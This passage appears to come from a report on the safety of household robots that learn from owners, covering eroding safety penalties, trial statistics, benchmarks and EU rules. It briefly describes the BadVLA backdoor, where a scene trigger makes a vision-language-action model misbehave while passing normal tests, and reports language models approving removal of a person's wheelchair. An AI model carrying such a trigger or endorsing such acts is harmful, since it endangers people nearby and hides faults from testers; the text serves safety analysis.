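Automatic limits are also needed because people sometimes teach robots to do dangerous things. Gu and colleagues observe that existing methods often don't account for people misstating what is safe. An owner may not realise that the path she is teaching crosses her son's favourite seat. In the extreme case, someone may deliberately give false signals.

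The mug's reward function shows how easily this could happen. Add a penalty for passing within a child's reach:

$$R = -L - w\,c - m\,d,$$

where $d$ is 1 if the mug passes within the child's reach and 0 if it doesn't, and $m$ is the weight on that risk. Suppose the manufacturer sets $m$ at 5, and a path clear of the child is 0.4 m longer. An impatient owner keeps pushing the arm back to the short path. If the robot learns from pushes as Losey and colleagues' robot did, with a step size of 0.5, each push lowers $m$ by 0.5. After nine pushes $m$ is 0.5 and the robot still goes round. After ten it is 0, and from then on the robot carries coffee past the child by itself.

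Raising the starting weight would only increase the number of pushes. If the manufacturer instead makes the area around the child a constraint in the filter that the owner's pushes can't alter, teaching can't weaken it. The disadvantage is that the owner can't correct it either. The robot would not hand a five-year-old a cup of cold milk, even if her parent wanted it to, unless the rule distinguishes cold milk from hot coffee.

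Malicious teaching can be harder to detect than mistakes. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack in which someone who controls a vision-language-action model's training makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the scene. In simulated tests, the attack worked almost every time and hardly affected ordinary performance, so a buyer who ran the usual tests would see nothing wrong. An owner who can only push the robot's arm or type a sentence has much less control than that attacker. But a company that trains one shared model on data from thousands of homes has to consider that some of the data may be malicious.

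Honest and accurate teaching can also cause harm when the robot is updated, because training changes the network weights it uses for everything. A correction may improve the behaviour it was meant to fix and worsen another. Kwon and colleagues' microwave correction broke more attempts than it repaired. It only added a fixed movement, but a developer who retrains a network also has to ask what else has changed.

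Suppose an update stops the robot from crossing laptops but makes it pass too close to a child on one trip in 1,000, up from one in 10,000. A test of 200 random trips would have about an 82% chance of missing the new fault. If the company sent the update at once to 10,000 robots making ten trips a day, they would make about 100 such passes on the first day. If it updated only 100 robots first, they would make about one. Companies that retrain on owners' corrections should therefore release updates gradually, repeat every test that an earlier version failed, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

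### Does the robot know what is dangerous?

A general model that can recognize household dangers could catch some harmful teaching before the robot acts on it. Several groups have tested whether such models do this.

For the 2025 paper *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, researchers at institutions including King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University gave harmful requests to language models that might control robots. Every model failed. For example, the models generally approved of a robot taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. In SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks in simulated homes, the most cautious of the systems first tested refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions.

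Those tests concern requests that are harmful in themselves, but many household dangers come from harmless requests in the wrong setting, such as "Give the mug to Tom" when Tom is two years old. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests whether a model recognises such dangers, using questions based on hospital injury reports and on images of real places. The researchers also had software write a "constitution", a list of rules for the robot, and revise the rules when they led to bad answers. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judgements in 84.3% of cases, more often than with human-written rules or none.

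That figure measures how often answers to the benchmark's questions matched human judgements, not how often a robot would complete a trip safely. Still, about one answer in six differed from the human judgement, which is too many for a model that is the only safeguard. The second version of the benchmark, from later in 2025, adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes unsafe, and tests whether models notice the risk and call for intervention. This is closer to a supervisor's job, but a model doing that job would also have to answer in time for the intervention to work.

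A robot may also fail to act on information its model contains. Its planner could correctly state that hot coffee is dangerous for toddlers, then pass the command "give Tom the mug, but keep it out of his reach" to a low-level policy that ignores the second half. The instruction-following tests in the previous sections make this a realistic concern. Newer models may well score higher on all these benchmarks than the 2025 models did, and a good score would make a model more useful as an extra check, but it would not measure how often the robot as a whole causes harm.

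### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence comes from running the robot many times and counting failures. If it has an unknown chance $p$ of causing harm on each trip and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

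After $n$ trips without harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk of harm per trip is about $3/n$. To show that this risk is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trips without harm. If one trip causes harm, it needs about 47,000 in total.

Even if none of Tau's first 200 cleanings had injured anyone, the upper bound on the risk of injury would be 1.5% per cleaning, or one in 67. Two hundred cleanings are too few to show that the robots are safe, but the bound isn't evidence that they are dangerous. Koch told CBS News that Tau plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At that pace, 30,000 cleanings would take 30 weeks. If the true risk of injury were one in 10,000, its robots would injure someone about every ten weeks.

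Most companies won't leave a policy unchanged for 30 weeks. In the worst case, an update makes the old trials irrelevant and the count starts again. A company that updated its policy weekly and required 30,000 new trips for each version would need 1.56 million trips a year. Some of the old evidence usually remains relevant, but the company has to explain why, for example by showing that the update can't affect how the robot moves near people.

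The trials must also resemble the use they are meant to represent. If a company records 100 trips in each of 300 homes, and the main danger is a feature of the home, such as a steep staircase, it has about 300 independent trials, not 30,000. The upper bound on the share of dangerous homes is then about 1%.

Supervision also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an injury-free record reflects the safety of the robot and its operator together. Suppose operators stepped in 30 times during 30,000 cleanings and nobody was hurt. If each of those moments would otherwise have ended in an injury, the robot alone would have hurt someone about once in 1,000 cleanings. Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. To judge whether that is safe, the company should look at what operators prevented and how serious it would have been, rather than rely on the number of injuries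 so far.

A company can reduce the number of trials by testing dangerous situations directly. Suppose a child is in the robot's way on one trip in 100. To keep the risk of hitting a child below one in 10,000 trips, the robot must fail in fewer than one in 100 of these encounters. About 300 staged tests with a child-sized dummy, all without a failure, would support that, compared with 30,000 ordinary trips. However, the tests cover only one hazard, and the result relies on the one-in-100 estimate and assumes that real children behave like the dummy. Supervisors can help by reporting how often such encounters occur and which hazards the staged tests have left out.

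Separating the safety filter from the policy has a similar advantage. If a company tests a speed limiter that no update can alter, the test results still apply to the limiter each time the company retrains the policy. The company still has to check that the new policy doesn't bring the robot into situations where the limiter can't help, such as carrying an open mug of coffee over a child's head.

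### Standards and law for robots that keep learning

Current rules work better for fixed limits than for a policy that changes. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, had a major revision in 2025 and now includes much of the earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. However, it excludes consumer products and service robots used around the public, so it covers neither home humanoids nor cleaning robots. Engineers can borrow its methods, but its assumptions about trained adult workers don't hold in a home with toddlers.

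ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, and requires the manufacturer to consider the risks of wrong decisions by the robot. It predates vision-language-action models by about a decade and doesn't set out how to reapprove a policy after the robot's owner has taught it something new.

Neither standard deals fully with robots that fall when they lose power. Work began in 2025 on a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which covers mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. The draft is for industrial robots, so a home humanoid would need another standard or a broader version of this one.

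Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding and due to apply from 20 January 2027. It explicitly covers machines whose behaviour continues to develop after sale, and requires manufacturers to assess the dangers that could foreseeably arise from those changes. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter the limits of its safety functions in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The ten pushes that gradually reduced the penalty for passing near a child would break this rule if that penalty were the robot's safety function.

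The regulation is strictest when machine learning performs a safety function, as when a self-learning system decides whether a person is close enough to trigger a stop. An independent body must then assess that system. If the learned policy only carries the mug and a conventional limiter protects people, the manufacturer can usually assess the robot itself. This encourages companies to keep learning out of the safety functions, which makes their evidence easier to preserve. But a conventional limiter can't recognise dangers such as hot coffee, so the rules are lightest for a design that leaves some household dangers to the learned policy.

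It is also unclear how far the regulation will apply to robots in homes. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's separate rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a manufacturer might argue that this exclusion covers a home robot with Wi-Fi. That argument would be harder to make for a robot that a cleaning company brings to its customers. Tau's homes in San Francisco are outside the EU's jurisdiction.

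Where the regulation does apply, someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A company that sells a robot with a button for teaching it new behaviour can hardly claim that it did not foresee owners using the button. It would therefore have to assess in advance what owners might teach the robot, including mistakes.
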